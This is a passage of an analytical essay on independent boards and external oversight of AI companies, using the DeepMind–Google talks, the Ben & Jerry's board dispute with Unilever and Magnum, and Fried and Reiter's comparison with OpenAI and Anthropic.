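Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017) argue in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* that ordinary independent directors are poorly placed to protect other investors from the founder who elects them. They therefore propose giving public investors the right to nominate some directors, veto their election or end their service. These directors would deal with conflicts of interest, such as the founder's pay or a merger with another of the founder's companies. The founder would stay in control, choosing most of the board and setting the company's strategy. Israel already requires the support of outside shareholders for certain directors, and Italy reserves board seats for candidates of minority investors.

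Meta's 2026 results suggest that a simple veto for the other shareholders might change the board's membership little. Without Zuckerberg's shares, only Elkann of the 12 directors would have lost. Songhurst got 97% of that vote, Kimmitt 90.8% and Xu 71.7%, so all three would have kept their seats and the same committee could have negotiated the Class C plan five months later. A right to nominate would probably matter more, since investors could then put forward someone who had promised to insist on an expiry date. A veto might still change how directors behave, because the committee's members would have known that the investors who later sued could vote them out the following spring.

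The proposal protects investors from the founder but does much less for people outside the company, and Bebchuk and Hamdani do not claim otherwise. An investors' director might have fought harder over Class C stock and still voted to release a risky model that promised high profits. Outside shareholders' votes on child safety and AI chatbots give little reason to expect such a director to do more for the public. A founder would also have to agree to these directors unless a law or a stock exchange required them.

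### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six AI companies, including Meta and xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic do not elect the directors on the safety committees, so such a committee could in principle overrule them. At Meta and SpaceX the founder elects every member and could replace those who blocked a release. An AI auditor's independence depends on who hires it, who can dismiss it and who reads its reports. Financial auditors have some authority over managers because the law requires an audit, regulators punish false accounts and a stock exchange can delist a company that fails to produce an audit. An AI auditor under the accord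 has no such backing, and a founder who dislikes its findings may be able to end its contract.

An auditor could still make it harder for directors to say they did not know. If Meta's directors ignore a written warning about a dangerous model, they risk an oversight suit like the one over Cambridge Analytica, in which their emails and minutes can become evidence. The accord might therefore have some legal force at Meta through ordinary company law. At SpaceX, a similar committee could receive the same warning, but a shareholder would need tens of billions of dollars in stock to sue over it.

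## Independent boards under an owner: DeepMind's proposal and Ben and Jerry's

Zuckerberg and Musk elect their own boards and have resisted giving up that power. The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, instead asked their owner, Google, to let a body it did not control oversee their technology. Google refused. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, the founders of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, did get an independent board from Unilever, the consumer-goods company that bought their business. The board had little public conflict with Unilever for two decades, but by January 2026 all its independent directors were gone.

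### DeepMind and Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a price that press reports put between $400 million and $650 million, and it set up an ethics board after the purchase. According to The Economist's magazine 1843, as relayed by 9to5Google, DeepMind's founders had obtained an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed in the year before the sale. The agreement was meant to stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. Under it, the ethics board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) that DeepMind built. The magazine's source for the agreement was an unnamed person familiar with the deal.

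If this account is right, Google conceded a lot, but only for an event that might never happen. The agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know who would decide that DeepMind had built such a system. Google and DeepMind also kept the membership of the ethics board secret.

The founders later asked for a separate legal status for the laboratory. Most of what outsiders know about these talks comes from a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report, which also relied on unnamed people. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofits use among the options. The founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging* quotes a press account in which Google replied that independence made no sense after the money it had put into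 DeepMind. Google ended the talks in late April 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

Few owners would pay for years of expensive research and then give up control of the results, so Google's answer is unsurprising. Outside overseers would have restrained Google, which could overrule the founders, at least as much as they restrained the founders, so the proposal was not purely a sacrifice on the founders' part.

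The founders had also lost most of their bargaining power by then. They could have refused to sell in 2014, but by 2021 they depended on Google's money and computers, and their only strong threat was to resign. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder and the chief executive, stayed. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put him in charge of the combined laboratory.

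### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Cohen and Greenfield made their demands before they sold Ben & Jerry's. They had founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and controlled it through supervoting stock after it went public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. Unilever bought the whole company in 2000 for a reported $326 million.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe the 11-seat board created in the sale of Ben & Jerry's. The owner fills two seats, one with the chief executive. The other nine belong to "Class I" directors, who elect one another and choose their own successors, much as the trustees of Anthropic's Trust do. None of the seats depends on the founders' votes. Under the merger agreement, the owner must remove a Class I director if a majority of that class asks for it in writing, and "shall not otherwise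 remove" one.

| Matter | Who decides |
| --- | --- |
| The social mission | The board has "primary responsibility" |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board can block a decision that would harm the brand's integrity |
| Gifts to charity | The board |
| Choice of chief executive | The owner, after consulting one or two directors in good faith |
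| Finance, operations and everything else | The owner |

Unilever's lawyers designed this structure to make its bid stand out, according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief by the former independent directors and the charity that the company funds. The brief quotes Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, on why the arrangement would last: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

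The directors say the board achieved a good deal in the first two decades. It resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. In 2008, it objected when the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept the factory open. The directors sometimes considered suing, but the public heard little about it.

### The licence in Israel

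In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. It would do this by not renewing the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its products in Israel and also supplied the West Bank. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not approved that sentence and told NBC so. Fried and Reiter think that Israeli law left no way to stop sales in the West Bank alone, because it forbids companies from refusing customers based on where they live.

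The announcement led to lawsuits against Unilever, criticism from senators and sales of its stock by state pension funds. In June 2022 Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued, arguing that Unilever needed its consent.

The two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human-rights groups that Anuradha Mittal, the board's chair, would choose. Unilever could refuse her choices if it had reasonable grounds. It later agreed to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

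The settlement led to a second lawsuit. Unilever rejected Mittal's first two choices, and an arbitrator found the rejections reasonable in March 2024. Unilever then rejected two more. According to Fortune (2024), the groups it blocked included Jewish Voice for Peace and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. The board sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had also stopped it from publishing statements about Gaza. Unilever denied the claims.

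### The chief executive, the money and the eligibility rules

Unilever could not abolish the board or dismiss its independent directors, but it chose the chief executive, who ran the company and managed all its staff. Dave Stever, who had worked at Ben & Jerry's for more than 30 years, held the job when the second lawsuit began. The Foundation alleges in its brief that Peter ter Kulve, the head of Unilever's ice cream business, told Stever in February 2024, "You need to fix your board", and threatened to dismiss him if the directors did not change. Stever was also allegedly criticised in his performance review for giving in to the directors too often.

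In March 2025 Unilever told the board it intended to replace Stever and gave the directors four days to respond. The brief says Unilever had decided this before anyone appointed the committee it was supposed to consult. Unilever says Stever resigned voluntarily. If the allegations are true, the duty to consult gave the directors very little say in whether he stayed. They could veto the chief executive's marketing, but he depended on Unilever for his job.

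The owner also had influence through money. The board decided how much went to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, but Unilever had to pay it. The Foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years. In April 2025 Unilever demanded an audit, the first in those 24 years, and in June it stopped the payments because, it said, the trustees were resisting "basic oversight". The plaintiffs say the audit found no wrongdoing, but they also say Unilever never gave them the auditor's report, so their claim is hard to check.

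An owner may reasonably ask where its money goes, and Mittal was both a trustee of the Foundation and the head of the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit that the Foundation supported. Fried and Reiter cite a press report that a watchdog group complained to the American tax authority about a payment of $104,000 between the two. But the plaintiffs say that Unilever later used arguments against Mittal that it had once denounced as "extreme personal slander". Unilever began the audit during a lawsuit that she was helping to lead, and the plaintiffs allege that it threatened the Foundation's future funding unless she left. The agreement's promise of continued gifts may have been weaker than the Foundation assumed, since Fried and Reiter report that it covered at least ten years after the sale. The Foundation disputes Unilever's reading of that clause.

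The third method was to change who could serve on the board. On 6 December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept 19.9% of the stock. Magnum had told investors that the separation would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed. Within about ten days it amended the bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served.

Mittal had joined the board in 2007, according to Dawn, so she lost her seat at once. Two of her colleagues, Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson, had also served too long. The new rules required the others to sign Magnum's code of conduct, but they resigned instead. The plaintiffs claim that the code would have given Magnum control over directors' personal phones and social media accounts, although Unilever had previously required directors to follow a similar code.

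Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had left by late January and that the remaining two had links to the owner. Magnum had also refused to seat Chris Miller, a former employee whom the independent directors had nominated. According to the plaintiffs, Ter Kulve, by then Magnum's chief executive, had earlier called Miller's appointment "excellent news".

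Magnum argues that it removed nobody. According to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*, the company says the directors had become "ineligible", some because of the term limit and others because of alleged misconduct. The plaintiffs answer that a rule ending a director's service has the same effect as a removal, and that the merger agreement contains no term limit.

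Term limits are sensible in themselves, particularly for a board whose members choose their own successors. But Magnum's rule counted past service, and so removed the chair who was suing Magnum's former parent. A limit that applied only to future directors would have been much easier to defend.

The departures also exposed a gap in the design. Only Class I directors can elect Class I directors, so a board without any has nobody to choose new ones, and the owner is the obvious party to step in. Magnum said in January that it planned to appoint a new independent chair, who would then appoint the others.

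### The ruling of August 2026 and the new directors

The plaintiffs added the December changes to their lawsuit. On 21 August 2026 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of its ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), a Reuters report. He held that the merger agreement gave the independent directors and the Foundation no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and the claims about missed payments can continue. Just Food quotes Magnum as saying that the judge had ruled on whether the claims could proceed, "not on their merits".

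This ruling matters for anyone who relies on a contract to protect a board. Ben & Jerry's is a party to the agreement, but its owner now controls it and is unlikely to let it sue. At a listed company other shareholders could bring a case, but the only shareholder of Ben & Jerry's is the owner the board exists to restrain. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) describes this as a general weakness of mission-driven companies with a single owner and argues that the parent should owe them something like a fiduciary duty. Unless the law changes, founders who sell could ask for a contract that gives the directors an express right to sue and money to pay their lawyers.

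In the same month, Ben & Jerry's appointed three new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that they have experience in environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech. Cohen accused Magnum of appointing them without authority. Nieuws.nl's *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk* reports that a Ben & Jerry's spokeswoman said Magnum had nothing to do with the appointments. If Magnum followed its January plan, both statements could be partly true, because Magnum would have chosen the chair, who would then have chosen the three directors. They may be good directors, but they have just seen what happened to their predecessors.

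The founders can now do little except campaign. Greenfield quit the company during the dispute. Cohen wants Magnum to sell Ben & Jerry's to investors who share its values and has threatened a boycott of Magnum's other brands. He told Wells-Spackman (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026) that the question was whether the company would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with".

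Mittal sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026, alleging a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026). In September, Magnum said she had been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). No court has ruled on either side's accusations.

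### Fried and Reiter's comparison with AI companies

Fried and Reiter see Ben & Jerry's as a warning to investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. They call its independent directors "self-appointed mission guardians", who can override investors and answer only to themselves. "Ben & Jerry's risk" is the danger that such guardians will do too much and harm both investors and their own mission. Critics usually worry about the opposite, that guardians will do too little because the company needs investors' money. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

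The directors failed by their own standards. Zinger had needed to renew his licence, and after they intervened he had permanent rights. But he lost the English brand names, and the directors won promises of millions of dollars for causes they supported, so it is a slight exaggeration to say they achieved the opposite of their mission.

The harm to Unilever's investors is harder to measure than Fried and Reiter suggest. They write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a short period around the announcement. But Unilever also published disappointing results at about that time, and the article they cite for the fall attributes it, in the headline, to rising commodity prices. The state pension funds that sold their Unilever stock held almost $1 billion of it, according to Gioino, which is less than 1% of a company then worth about $150 billion. The dispute was expensive and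 embarrassing for Unilever, but nobody has separated its effect on the share price from that of the company's other problems.

A more serious problem is that the directors of Ben & Jerry's had much less power than their counterparts at AI companies. They could object to how the chief executive used the brand, but they could not dismiss him or, as it turned out, stop Unilever from transferring part of the brand to someone else. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, appoints its company's whole board. Ben & Jerry's is therefore better evidence about guardians who have a veto without control of management than about guardians who have both.

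Fried and Reiter's second example is OpenAI's board in 2023, which did have full control. They treat Altman's dismissal as at least partly an attempt to protect safety, and count it as a failure because he returned and several safety-minded researchers later left. But WilmerHale did not think safety was the reason, and nobody knows how safe OpenAI would be if the directors had not dismissed Altman. The comparison covers only three companies, one of which has not yet had a serious conflict, so a different reading of OpenAI changes the result a great deal.

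The missions differ too. Stopping ice cream sales in the West Bank was a political statement about a conflict that Ben & Jerry's had not caused, whereas directors who stop the release of a dangerous AI model would be preventing harm from their own company's product. Fried and Reiter accept that AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity, and they do not claim to know whether society would be better off without OpenAI's guardians. They worry that guardians at one or two companies will achieve little, because competitors will take the profitable opportunities those companies turn down. This is a fair point about a race to build more powerful models, but it is less persuasive about an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI could have prevented by controlling its own agents, whatever its competitors did.

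The comparison is more useful as a warning about how such bodies change. The first Class I directors came from the board that had agreed to the sale. Twenty years later, their successors were fighting over an issue that was not among the mission priorities written into the company's documents in 2000. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust could change in the same way. Owners or investors may want a way to remove bad guardians, but Magnum's conduct shows how readily they might use the same power against guardians who were merely inconvenient.

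Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose fully protected guardians again. A little evidence already supports this. Sutskever and Murati have each founded an AI company since leaving OpenAI, and Gioino notes that neither company adopted such a structure.

### Companies owned by foundations

Guardians and investors do coexist for long periods at some other companies. Foundations or similar bodies control the car-parts supplier Bosch and the clothing company Patagonia, which have no outside investors. The chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk are controlled in the same way but do have outside investors. Fried and Reiter set both aside because the foundations' missions closely match investors' interests.

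Foundation ownership is common in Denmark. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with companies that had other kinds of owner. The foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. Founders are probably more likely to leave a healthy company to a foundation than a failing one, which may explain part of the difference in survival. The lower turnover could mean that foundations are patient, or that they are slow to dismiss managers who perform badly.

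Novo Nordisk is a recent exception to that slowness. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about three quarters of the company's votes but little more than a quarter of its stock. In October 2025 the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave because they could not agree with the Foundation on how much of the board to replace. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the Foundation and had once run the company, took over from Lund the following month. The Foundation had the votes to elect whomever it wanted, so it did not need to rewrite eligibility rules or withhold money. Novo Nordisk had been losing ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and the Foundation wanted it to compete better, as most other shareholders presumably did.
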